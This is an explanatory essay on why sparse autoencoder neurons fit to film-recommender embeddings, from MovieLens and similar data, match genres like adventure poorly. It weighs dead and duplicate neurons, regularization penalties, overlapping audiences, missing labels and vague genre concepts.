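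Early in training, the L1 penalty (the λ term in the loss) can silence neurons for rare concepts. A neuron's threshold term rises only if vⱼ·r, the error that its direction could still repair, averages more than λ/2 over the films on which it fires. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a barely trained neuron fires on 100 films. Four belong to the concept it could learn and have a repairable error of 0.8 each, while the rest have none. The average is 0.032, which is below λ/2 = 0.05, so the threshold term falls and the neuron fires on fewer films. If ten of the 100 films belonged to the concept, the average would be 0.08 and the term would rise.

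The neuron may still survive if it stops firing on the irrelevant films first. Once it fires only on its own concept, the concept's rarity matters much less, because the penalty lowers each activation by the same λ/2 however often the concept occurs. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) gives a more general condition under which a penalty lowers a neuron's average score at every training step.

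### How two neurons become one

If two neurons have the same encoder row, threshold term and decoder direction, they receive the same gradients and stay identical for the rest of training. Random starting weights make exact copies practically impossible, but Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Collapse* that the noise from computing each gradient on a small random batch of data can pull similar neurons together. The difference between two neurons' gradients shrinks as the neurons approach each other.

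Suppose the distance between two neurons grows by 21% in a random half of the steps and shrinks by 19% in the other half. On average it grows by 1% per step, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.21 · 0.81 ≈ 0.98, so over many steps it almost certainly shrinks towards zero. Noise can therefore merge two neurons even where the average gradient pushes them apart.

Chen and colleagues found large groups of nearly identical neurons in two image classifiers, and higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. They did not test autoencoders, whose loss may treat copies differently. An L1 penalty is the same for two copies that each fire at half strength as for one neuron at full strength, so it does not remove copies in general. Oursland (2026) argues in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* that it does, because copies add activity without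 improving the reconstruction. The L1 penalty does discourage copies when the weights are tied, as in Arviv and colleagues' autoencoder, because two copies then need 41% more total activity to give the same reconstruction. Top-K also discourages copies, since they take up two of the k places.

Close copies appear to be rare in large autoencoders for language models. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in some autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, between 10 and 100 neurons had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. The share was larger for an image model.

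*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends decoder cosine as the measure of redundancy. On narrow embeddings, cosine is not enough by itself, because two related genres may have similar directions. Two neurons with similar decoder directions are duplicates only if they also fire on nearly the same films.

### From lost neurons to shared ones

If, hypothetically, four neurons die and three become copies of others in an autoencoder with 22 neurons for 18 film genres, 15 distinct neurons remain. Some genres must then share a neuron or go without one, even if no neuron represents a decade or popularity. As with a dictionary that was too small from the start, the training loss then favours feature hedging.

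Arviv and colleagues' published results for matrix factorization include 16 named concepts, one of which is popularity, leaving at least six of the 22 neurons unexplained. These neurons could be dead, duplicate other neurons, or respond to something that has no clear label. Each neuron's firing rate and the correlations between neurons would show which.

Lost neurons are a weaker explanation for Klenitskiy and colleagues' adventure neuron. Their average genre correlation hardly changed above 256 neurons, so about seven in eight of the 2,048 neurons would have to be lost before the dictionary became too small, unless the losses were mainly among the neurons needed to represent adventure.

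### The KL penalty

Arviv and colleagues avoided Top-K because of dead neurons. They combined an L1 penalty with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each neuron, it is

ρ·log(ρ/pⱼ) + (1 − ρ)·log((1 − ρ)/(1 − pⱼ)),

where ρ is a target that all neurons share. They call pⱼ the activation rate, but their formula computes it as the neuron's average activation over a batch. A neuron that fires on 5% of films at strength 1 therefore counts the same as one that fires on half of them at strength 0.1. The penalty is zero when pⱼ equals ρ and rises on either side.

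As pⱼ approaches zero, the slope of the penalty grows without limit, which strongly counteracts a neuron's decline into inactivity. But the penalty can change a neuron's weights only through films on which the neuron fires. Once a ReLU neuron stops firing on every film, its gradient from this penalty is zero too, so the penalty can prevent a neuron from dying but cannot revive a dead one. Arviv and colleagues write that their method eliminates the problem of dead neurons, but they give no count of them.

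The shared target may favour splitting common concepts as well as pooling rare ones. Suppose that ρ is 0.1, one genre covers 40% of films, and two others cover 4% each. No film has more than one of these genres, and every activation is 1. Three neurons could divide the genres in two ways:

| Arrangement | Average activations | Total KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per genre | 0.40, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.293 |
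| Common genre split in half, rare genres pooled | 0.20, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.076 |

Pooling makes the reconstruction worse, but not by much if the rare genres are similar. If their directions have a cosine of 0.9, a neuron midway between them adds an average squared error of only 0.004. A weight of 0.02 on the KL penalty would be enough to favour the second arrangement, provided that splitting the common genre doesn't otherwise increase the loss.

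This inference from the formula is untested, but the results of Arviv and colleagues are compatible with it. In matrix factorization, drama, comedy and action each have a general neuron and a 1990s neuron, while westerns, film noir and fantasy, the rarest genres in MovieLens 1M, have none. However, rare genres also contribute little to the reconstruction error, so an autoencoder without the KL penalty might neglect them too. Training one with the penalty's weight set to zero would help separate the two explanations. Another option is to vary the target. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mention a method that sets different target frequencies for different groups of neurons.

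Keeping every neuron active does not make the neurons distinct. Oursland trained a network of 64 neurons without a decoder on images of handwritten digits. With the main loss alone, all 64 died. Adding a penalty on neurons whose output hardly varies left none dead, but many were redundant. The squared correlations between different neurons added up to 1,875, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68. Also penalizing correlation cut the total to 29. A reconstruction loss already discourages some redundancy, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary autoencoder.

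### Reviving dead neurons

One of the older remedies, resampling, gives dead neurons new weights. The version in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) works as follows:

1. Find the neurons that have not fired.
2. Draw a random input for each and compute the reconstruction error on it.
3. Set the neuron's decoder direction to that error, scaled to length 1.
4. Set its encoder row to a tenth of the same vector and its threshold term to zero.

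Each neuron thus restarts in a direction that the other neurons reconstruct badly. In a small catalogue, though, two dead neurons may be assigned similar films and restart as near-copies of each other.

Auxiliary losses train dead neurons to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that up to 90% of neurons die without any remedy. With an auxiliary loss and an encoder that started as the transpose of the decoder, only 7% died in an autoencoder with 16 million neurons. *Explanations that Transfer* reports that dead neurons fell from 2,713 to 38 in an autoencoder with 64 active neurons trained on Gemini embeddings.

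The auxiliary loss also applies ReLU, so a neuron with only negative scores still gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the loss mainly keeps the scores of weak neurons from dropping below zero. In an autoencoder for the protein model ESM3, about 75% of neurons were dead at the end of training without the auxiliary loss, and about 25% with it. Starting the shared offset at the centre of the data kept the percentage of dead neurons close to zero.

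An autoencoder with 2,048 neurons also captured more known biological concepts with centring (100 of 187) than one with 8,192 neurons did without it (73). An autoencoder can therefore lose more concepts to dead neurons than it gains from being four times larger. Centring is just as easy to apply to film embeddings, but it will help only if γ is high.

### Features that vanish from living neurons

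A neuron can also be alive and still miss films that it should detect. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse this for an autoencoder with tied weights, no thresholds and no activity penalty. Suppose an embedding of two numbers stores "horror" along the first, and "romance" and "war" in opposite directions along the second. A film with strengths of 0.5 for horror, 1.0 for romance and 0.8 for war has the embedding (0.5, 0.2). Neurons with exactly the right three directions return 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so war is not detected, and romance, the film's strongest feature, appears weaker than horror.

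Cui and colleagues prove that, for arrangements of this kind, neurons with the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss, so better training would not help. Autoencoders recover the features perfectly only when the features almost never occur together. Cui and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 200 neurons on artificial 20-dimensional embeddings containing 200 features. As the features became rarer, each neuron responded to fewer of them.

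One remedy, a reweighted autoencoder, gives less weight to the error in embedding coordinates that mix more features. It treats higher variance as a sign that a coordinate mixes fewer features. In artificial data, this brought the activations closer to the true features when many features occurred together. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a score for how well a language model can explain the neurons rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

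The method may not transfer to matrix factorization. Rotating all user and film vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so a single coordinate and its variance have little meaning on their own. The theory also assumes that overlapping features point away from each other, but the features for action and adventure probably point in similar directions. If so, each would strengthen the other's neuron instead of cancelling it.

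### Consistency regularization

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that compares neurons across a whole batch. For each neuron, they find the one with the most similar decoder direction and compute

ρ² · (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖),

where ρ is now the cosine between the two directions (or zero if it is negative), and z₁ and z₂ list the two neurons' activations on all inputs in the batch. Suppose a concept occurs in four films at strength 1. If one neuron covers all four, the two lengths are 2 and 0, for a sum of 2. If each neuron covers two films, the sum is 2.83. An L1 penalty would be 4 either way. The new penalty therefore favours a single neuron for the concept, and it also pushes similar directions apart.

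Over five runs on Gemma-2-2b, the average cosine similarity between a neuron and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.33 to 0.10. Absorption fell from 0.19 to 0.07, while reconstruction quality stayed the same.

The cosine is meant to protect distinct concepts, which Jin and colleagues expect to be nearly perpendicular. They warn that merging neurons without this protection would collapse independent features into one. The protection is much weaker in 20 dimensions. If action and adventure have a cosine of 0.8, the penalty applies to them at 64% of its full strength and could merge neurons that researchers want to keep apart. Jin and colleagues mention a risk to distinct features with moderately similar directions.

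### Different runs, different neurons

If the starting weights affect which neurons are lost, different training runs should lose different neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted two neurons as the same if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In autoencoders with about 131,000 neurons trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of neurons had a counterpart in the other run. In autoencoders with about 33,000 neurons trained on Pythia-160M, 42% did. Many of the neurons without a counterpart were easy to interpret, so a neuron with a clear label may not reappear in another run.

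Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. With Top-K and 64 active neurons, 52% of neurons reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. With ReLU and an L1 penalty at similar sparsity, the figures were 81% and 0.3%, although reconstruction was worse. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1 penalties and in smaller autoencoders. Both findings suggest the 22 neurons of Arviv and colleagues would vary less between runs than the neurons in these large Top-K dictionaries, but confirming this would require more than their single runs.

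Neurons that vary between runs may still reflect real structure in the embedding. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial embeddings of 32 numbers from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Neurons for the other 80 features reappeared in almost every run, but neurons for those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane each time but divided it up differently. If action, adventure and several related genres lie in a similarly flat region of a film embedding, one run might give adventure its own neuron and the next might not, even if only the starting weights changed.

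## Third explanation: the data do not separate the concepts

If the same people watch action and adventure films, a recommender trained on viewing records gains no accuracy by distinguishing between the two genres. A wider embedding or a larger autoencoder would not help, because the distinction is missing from the records.

The problem could lie in any of three datasets. Viewing records train the recommender and limit what its embeddings can contain. A sample of those embeddings trains the autoencoder and affects which distinctions get a neuron. Researchers use genre labels only to evaluate the neurons afterwards, so inaccurate labels can make a good neuron look bad. Klenitskiy and colleagues kept the first two datasets separate by training the recommender on the histories of 60% of their training users and computing the autoencoder's training embeddings from the other 40%.

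### Concepts that always occur together

Suppose concept A adds a direction a to an embedding and concept B adds a direction b. If the two always occur together in the same proportion, they contribute s(a + b) to every embedding that contains them, where s is their strength. But a + w and b − w also sum to a + b for any vector w, so infinitely many pairs of directions fit the data equally well. Labels do not help, because the items with A are the same as the items with B. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) notes that no method can separate such concepts without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of exceptions to this pattern are enough.

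In practice, the number of exceptions matters. The table takes 100 films with A and varies how many of them also have B.

| Films with A and B | Films with A alone | Error in the estimate of b | Gain from a second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | no estimate possible | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.46σ | 1.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20σ | 12.7% |

The estimate of b is the average embedding of the films with both concepts minus the average of those with A alone, and σ is the random variation in each coordinate. The gain is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that the best single neuron misses. It comes from the same eigenvalue calculation used for feature hedging, with perpendicular directions of length 1.

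When the concepts coincide in 95% of films, only five films in 100 distinguish them. A classifier trained on labels could still use those five, but an autoencoder would gain so little from a second neuron that the sparsity penalty or a more common pattern could easily outweigh the gain. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a threshold for how often features may occur together. This threshold determines both whether the features are identifiable and whether the paper's training algorithm can recover them all.

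Similar directions cause a related problem, even if the concepts often occur separately. A standard result in sparse coding guarantees a unique set of activations only if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 concepts are active, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. With μ = 0.3, the guarantee covers up to two active concepts. If the directions for action and adventure had a cosine of 0.9, it would cover only one, so it would not apply to a film that is both. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes conditions of this kind and notes that whether trained autoencoders meet them is poorly understood.

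### One audience, one embedding

Matrix factorization moves films with the same audience towards the same vector, whether the embedding has 20 numbers or 2,000. If the user vectors stay fixed, the penalty on large numbers gives the loss for each film's vector a single minimum. Two films with exactly the same viewers have the same minimum, so no autoencoder could tell them apart, although in practice the random choice of unwatched pairs adds small differences between their vectors.

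Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023), in *Feature Collapse*, studied the same effect in a simple language task. They divided 1,200 words into three categories of 400, such as vegetables, dairy products and meat. Each class of sentences had a fixed sequence of 15 categories, and a random word from the right category filled each place. The network had to name the class, so replacing "potato" with "lettuce" never changed the correct answer. Each word embedding had 100 dimensions, but the 1,200 words ended up close to three points that formed a triangle in a plane, so the other 98 dimensions were practically unused. Laurent and colleagues also proved that words with the same role get the same vector, given unlimited data and certain symmetries in the task.

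This merging was useful because it let the network classify new sentences perfectly after only five examples of each class. A recommender that treats two genres alike may likewise be working well.

When some words were much more common than others, embeddings within a category still pointed in the same direction, but those of common words were longer. Normalising the embeddings removed this difference. If film embeddings behave the same way without normalisation, a blockbuster and an obscure film with the same kind of audience would activate the same neurons, but the blockbuster would activate them more strongly. Popular films would then dominate the lists of top items that researchers use to name neurons.

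Real audiences always differ somewhat from film to film, but the concepts their ratings can separate depend on which differences between films those audiences reflect. *GenZ* (2025) describes embeddings of 32 numbers for films in the Netflix Prize dataset, computed from the ratings of 480,189 users. A language model repeatedly compared groups of films that the current list of features predicted badly and proposed a new yes-or-no feature to tell the groups apart. On the 512 most-watched films, the resulting 27 features predicted the embeddings of unseen films with a cosine similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for features that GPT-5 suggested from the task description alone.

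GPT-5's suggestions were mostly about content, such as plot, tone and setting. The better list relied more on Academy Awards, franchises, particular actors, release dates and the composer John Williams. It included comedy, horror and science fiction as separate features, but action and adventure appeared only together, along with heist films and spy thrillers. This is only weak evidence that the audiences overlap, because the wording came from the language model.

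In *Which movie genres share the same fans?*, Follows measured taste more directly, using 32 million MovieLens ratings. Follows calculated each genre's share of a user's ratings of four stars or more, correlated these shares across users, and plotted the genres on a two-dimensional map. Horror is far from every other genre. Children's films, animation and musicals are close together, as are action, science fiction and thrillers. Adventure is near the centre, which Follows interprets as broad appeal. A film with two labels counts towards both genres, so some of the closeness between genres comes from the labelling. Still, horror, which has the most distinctive audience, also has the best neuron in the study by Klenitskiy and colleagues, and adventure has one of the worst.

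### How much the genres overlap

Few genres in MovieLens 1M overlap so closely that they would be impossible to separate. *python大作业*, a student's analysis of the dataset, counts 105 animated films and 251 children's films, so at least 146 children's films are not animated. It also counts 503 action films and 283 adventure films, so at least 220 action films are not adventure films.

The film list itself, of which the research group SINBAD2 hosts a copy, shows how many films have both labels. These are the figures for the first 512 films:

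| Genres | Films with both | Share of the smaller genre | Share of the larger genre | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation and children's | 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 35 | 0.43 |
| Adventure and action | 19 | 19 of 39 | 19 of 78 | 0.27 |

Most of these films date from the mid-1990s, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the list. In this part, 98 films have the action label, the adventure label or both, and 79 of them have only one, which is far more than five in 100. Animation is closer to the difficult case because it is nested within children's films, as "superhero film" was within "action" in the hedging example, but four out of five children's films are not animated.

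The list also suggests another reason adventure has no good neuron. Of the 20 adventure films without an action label, 16 are children's films, such as *Lassie* and *Casper*. Adventure therefore consists largely of action films, such as *GoldenEye*, and children's films, and the two groups probably have quite different audiences. A single neuron for the genre would have to fire on both groups but not on other action or children's films.

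This could explain the adventure neuron that Klenitskiy and colleagues found. If the neuron mainly detects the first group, it should correlate with the action label and miss many adventure films, and it does both. This could also explain why adventure is near the centre of Follows' map, since its position would be an average of two dissimilar audiences. The viewing records would then separate films quite well, but into different groups from those the labels define.

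### Rare genres and the autoencoder's training data

An autoencoder for MovieLens 1M has very little training data. RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 1M Details* lists 3,706 rated films and 6,040 users. Matrix factorization gives each film and user one vector, so there are fewer than 10,000 distinct vectors. Arviv and colleagues trained their autoencoder on sampled pairs of users and films, which repeats these vectors without adding new ones. The whole list has only 44 films labelled as film noir.

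The transformer that Klenitskiy and colleagues studied produces a new vector at every step of every viewing history, so their autoencoder probably had millions of vectors to train on. Film noir and westerns each make up only 1% to 2% of the entries, yet the neurons that best match them have correlations of 0.40 and 0.44, higher than drama's 0.32. Rarity alone therefore doesn't prevent a genre from getting a neuron. Arviv and colleagues found no neuron for either genre, but Klenitskiy and colleagues also had about 90 times as many neurons, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of having more data.

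How rare a genre is also depends on how the researchers sample films for the autoencoder. If every film is equally likely, documentaries (127 films) appear almost three times as often as film noir. If the researchers sample from viewing records, film noir appears more than twice as often as documentaries, because it has 18,261 ratings to their 7,910. *American Beauty*, with 3,428 ratings, would appear thousands of times as often as a film with a single rating. The recommender and the labels are the same in both cases, but a neuron for a given genre reduces the autoencoder's training loss by a different amount.

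Films with few ratings also have less reliable embeddings. *GenZ* removed all ratings of one film from the Netflix data and restored them user by user. The film's embedding had an average cosine similarity with the original of only about 0.38 after 1,000 users, many of whom had not rated the film, and about 0.57 after 4,000. A rare genre of little-watched films may therefore be scattered across the embedding even if its eventual audience is distinctive.

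To isolate the effect of an autoencoder's training data, Mueller and colleagues left two language models unchanged and generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They repeated certain sentences so that two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together more often. They then measured how well each concept correlated with its best neuron.

One type of autoencoder (SpADE) and classifiers trained with labels were stable up to a correlation of about 0.5 between the concepts, then became worse. Another type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences in which concepts change, was stable even at a correlation of 1. Such pairs are hard to obtain for films, since nobody can change a film's genre and leave everything else the same.

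The label correlations of 0.43 and 0.27 in the film list are below the level at which Mueller and colleagues saw a decline. But a recommender learns from audiences, and two genres can share an audience without sharing films. Mueller and colleagues also had far more data than MovieLens provides.

Their method suggests an experiment that does not require retraining the recommender. Researchers could train the autoencoder on a larger share of films labelled action or adventure but not both. In the calculation above, raising that share from 5% to 50% increases the gain from a second neuron about tenfold. If the two labels then got separate neurons, the embedding must already have contained the difference between them.

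### Missing and wrong labels

A perfect neuron can have low purity if the labels are incomplete. Suppose a neuron's top 50 films are all crime films, but a random fifth of all crime films lack the label. The expected purity is then 0.80 instead of 1, and the measured purity will often fall anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 by chance. Over the top 10 films, there is an 11% chance that the purity is 1 and a 12% chance that it is 0.6 or less.

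According to the dataset's documentation, reproduced in *MovieLens 1M Dataset*, people entered most of the films by hand and errors may exist. Later MovieLens lists contain many additional genre labels. In one extract from such a list on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, six of 14 films have at least one genre that the 1M list lacks. *The Lion King*, for example, is now also labelled as adventure. In a second extract there, seven of 16 films have gained a genre.

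Crime is the most striking case, since four of these 30 films have the crime label in the later list but lacked it in MovieLens 1M. This supports Arviv and colleagues' claim that their crime neuron fires on unlabelled crime films, though four films are too few to estimate how many labels are missing. All five action films in the extracts already had their label, so missing labels seem a weaker explanation for the impure action neuron. The later list is not necessarily correct either. It adds "IMAX", a film format, and removes the romance label from *The Crow*.

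Labels can also be wrong. *Item2Vec* (2016) compares embeddings of musical artists with genres from a web catalogue. Many artists that seemed misplaced in the embedding had a wrong label or mixed genres. For several of them, the most common genre among their nearest neighbours was correct.

Missing labels affect purity much more than they affect other scores. If a fifth of the labels were missing for a genre that truly covers 10% of films, a perfect neuron would still have a correlation of 0.88 with the remaining labels. Its sensitivity would remain 1, because it would fire on every film that still had the label.

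Missing labels therefore cannot explain the adventure neuron that Klenitskiy and colleagues found. If a neuron fired equally strongly on every true adventure film and on nothing else, missing labels could reduce its correlation to 0.31 only if adventure films made up 78% of the viewing entries, three times the share that carries the label. This neuron also would not have a sensitivity of 42%.

### Same data, different concepts

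The viewing records cannot be the whole explanation, because Arviv and colleagues found action and adventure neurons in matrix factorization but not in neural collaborative filtering. Both recommenders were trained on the same records, so those records must contain whatever the matrix factorization neurons detect. Even if every model tested had failed to separate the two genres, the records could still contain a difference between them.

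*A multinomial probabilistic model for movie genre predictions* (2016) reports that users' ratings in MovieLens 1M predict the genres of films held back from training fairly well. Three- and four-star ratings were more useful than five-star ratings, apparently because they are more common. However, the test was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of a film's genres, and about half the films have more than one. Always answering "drama" would be right for 41% of the films in the dataset.

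The classifiers that Klenitskiy and colleagues trained with genre labels had an average correlation of 0.70 with the genres, compared with 0.44 for the best neurons. Viewing histories must therefore contain much information about genre that single neurons do not isolate. Some of the 0.70 may come from recognising individual films, because the same popular films appear in many users' histories. The average may also combine genres that the histories separate easily, such as horror, with genres they hardly separate at all, such as adventure.

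The random seed also matters, even when the recommender and dataset stay the same. Paulo and Belrose conclude from the differences between their runs that a set of neurons is one useful way to divide up a model's internal vectors, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

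## Fourth explanation: the concept itself is vague

If informed people disagree about which films are adventures, no neuron can match the adventure label perfectly, even with an ideal embedding and autoencoder. Klenitskiy and colleagues suspect that loose genre definitions caused their weakest genre neurons. Spišák and colleagues think vagueness, combined with popularity, is the most likely reason that three kinds of space film share a neuron.

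### Four kinds of ambiguity

People call a category "ambiguous" for at least four reasons, and a good autoencoder would respond to each differently.

| Reason | Example | Suitable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A word has two senses | "garage", for 1960s rock or 1990s British dance music | two unrelated neurons |
| A concept has borderline cases | *Jaws* as a horror film | one neuron that fires weakly on them |
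| Two concepts overlap | *GoldenEye*, both action and adventure | two neurons that both fire |
| People cut a scale into bins | four stars or five | one neuron whose activity rises along the scale |

Strictly speaking, only borderline cases count as vagueness. Two people arguing about garage music can settle the argument by saying which style they mean, and nobody has to choose between action and adventure for *GoldenEye* because it can be both. But people who have seen *Jaws* many times may still disagree about whether it is a horror film, and no further fact about the film would settle the question. A scale divided into bins has borderline cases at every boundary, which may be one reason Zhang and colleagues found four-star reviews the hardest to separate from the rest.

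"Adventure" may be more like "garage", which is ambiguous, than like *Jaws*, which is a borderline case. The label covers both action films such as *GoldenEye* and children's films such as *Lassie*. People may agree that both are adventures while using one word for two kinds of film. Splitting the label in two would solve that problem, but it would not help with borderline cases.

### Borderline films and unusual ones

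The classic puzzle about vagueness is the paradox of the heap. In a film version, someone removes the fighting from an action film one second at a time. No single cut seems to change the genre, yet after enough cuts no action is left. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) allows many acceptable boundaries and counts a statement as true only if it is true under all of them. Lotfi Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) lets things belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1.

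These theories lead to different ways of grading a neuron. If Williamson is right, every borderline film has a correct label, which the dataset may have wrong. On Fine's theory, neither label is true of a borderline film, so it would make sense to leave such films out of the score. If membership comes in degrees, a neuron that fires at half strength on a film that only half counts as horror is exactly right. Purity and the genre correlations use yes-or-no labels, so they don't measure whether the neuron gets the degree right.

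Even when everyone agrees on a film's genre, a neuron may fire weakly on the film because it is unusual for that genre. Weak firing therefore may not mean that the concept is vague. Eleanor Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, asked people to rate how good an example of a category various things were. They rated oranges among the best examples of fruit and olives among the worst. But a poor example can still clearly belong to its category, as an ostrich is clearly a bird despite being an unusual one.

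McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, measured doubts about membership itself by asking people the same questions on two occasions. For items between clear members and clear non-members, people changed their answers about 22% of the time. So even a dataset labelled by one careful person would contain some arbitrary labels.

### How much people disagree

Most datasets keep only one label per item, which hides any disagreement about it. *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes an exception, a dataset of 511,400 human judgments on 10,000 small photographs, about 51 for each. The dataset keeps the full spread of answers across ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Some of the disagreement comes from poor image quality rather than vagueness, because the photographs are only 32 pixels wide and a person with a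 clear concept of "cat" may still be unable to tell whether a blur is a cat or a dog.

Experiments on music have a similar problem. In *Scanning the Dial* (2008), Gjerdingen and Perrott played short excerpts to students, who chose among ten genres. With three-second excerpts, the students' answers matched the existing labels about 70% of the time. The mismatches could come from vague genres, but also from short excerpts, inexperienced listeners or questionable labels.

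The genres added to films in later MovieLens lists are only a rough measure of disagreement, since the later editors may have applied labels more freely. To measure vagueness, researchers would need to ask several people who know a film well to assign its genres, and give them all the same instructions.

### A ceiling on the score

Disagreement limits the score any neuron can reach. Suppose 1,000 films fall into three groups, and each film's label comes from one person chosen at random.

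| Group | Films | People who would say "adventure" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear adventures | 100 | 100% |
| Borderline films | 200 | 50% |
| Clearly something else | 700 | 0% |

On average, 200 films get the label: all the clear adventures and half the borderline films. A neuron that responds to the kind of film cannot tell which borderline films happened to get it. The best it can do is to fire in proportion to p, the share of people who would say "adventure". Its correlation with the labels is then

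√(Var(p) / (q(1 − q))),

where q is the share of films that carry the label, here 0.2. The variance of p is 0.11, so the ceiling is √(0.11/0.16), or 0.83.

Researchers can estimate this ceiling from two annotators' labels. The fraction under the root equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far agreement exceeds chance. In the example, two annotators would agree on 90% of the films, compared with 68% if each gave the label to a random 20% of films. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69, and its square root is again 0.83.

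The adventure neuron that Klenitskiy and colleagues found has a correlation of 0.31. If vagueness alone explained this, kappa would be about 0.10, so two people labelling films as adventures would agree only slightly more often than chance. That is hard to believe, because some films, such as *GoldenEye*, are clearly adventures. Others are surely borderline, but something other than vagueness must explain most of the shortfall in correlation.

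Vagueness is an even weaker explanation for low purity. In the example, a neuron's top 50 films could all be clear adventures, which would give a purity of 1 despite the 200 borderline films. MovieLens 1M has 503 films labeled as action. If at least 50 of them are clear cases, vagueness doesn't prevent a pure top 50. Yet Arviv and colleagues' action neuron has a purity of only 0.60.

The ceiling also depends on how a dataset combines its annotators' labels. If 70% of people would call a film an adventure, a single annotator gives it that label 70% of the time, but a majority of 11 annotators does so 92% of the time. Majority labels therefore raise the ceiling by making borderline films look clearer than they are.

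### Concepts as sets of examples

A more radical argument is that human vocabulary as a whole is at fault. Zhang and colleagues contrast the Platonic view, that a concept is an abstract entity existing independently of its examples, with the view that a concept is just the set of things it applies to. They adopt the second view because it matches how researchers name neurons, so they treat a neuron as "shared" only in relation to human words.

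In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent new words for the concepts that machines use. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI language model that tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. They would give its concept a new name as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They also cite an experiment in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that people had no words for.

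An obvious objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy to use and hard to combine, as they would be if we had to talk about houses without the word "house". However, they assume that machines and people have different concepts. For a film neuron, somebody would still have to show that the action and adventure films that activate it have something else in common.

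Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, tried to show something of this kind in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which is about the units inside image and language models rather than those of autoencoders. One unit in the image model InceptionV1 had long been a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a unit, because it responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects V shapes, in excerpts that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. The Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that the unit also fires on pool tables but not on a snail's shell. According to Head Topics, in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the unit does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

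Cammarata writes that polysemanticity (one unit's response to several unrelated concepts) is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". One unit in a language model fired mainly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. This mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words with "pr". Other units came to detect text associated with what they already detected. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

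By this standard, most units have one meaning. In a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL, Cammarata judged that about 70% had a single main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata's earlier project interpreted only 1.7% of that model's units. The estimates for the newer Qwen3-32B, which count a unit's positive and negative sides separately, are that 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Thezvi warns against reading 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

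The main dispute is over what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely and that several of its examples still mix concepts, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. A neuron for action and adventure could count as having one meaning with a related offshoot, or two meanings, and that choice would determine whether there is a problem to explain.

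If every set of examples is a concept, every neuron trivially has exactly one. Saying that a neuron has one concept is informative only if a short description of that concept also predicts how the neuron responds to new examples. "V shape" does this, because it predicts that the neuron will respond to pool tables but not to snail shells. "Action or adventure" might do it too, but it would be a poor discovery if the two genres had nothing in common.

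Zhang and colleagues tested how well neurons match the first letters of words, which are human concepts with no borderline cases. They examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b. For each letter, they took the most selective neuron that fired on at least 70% of the words and word fragments beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these neurons closely matched their letter. For instance, the neuron for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", so it detects something like a "b" near the start.

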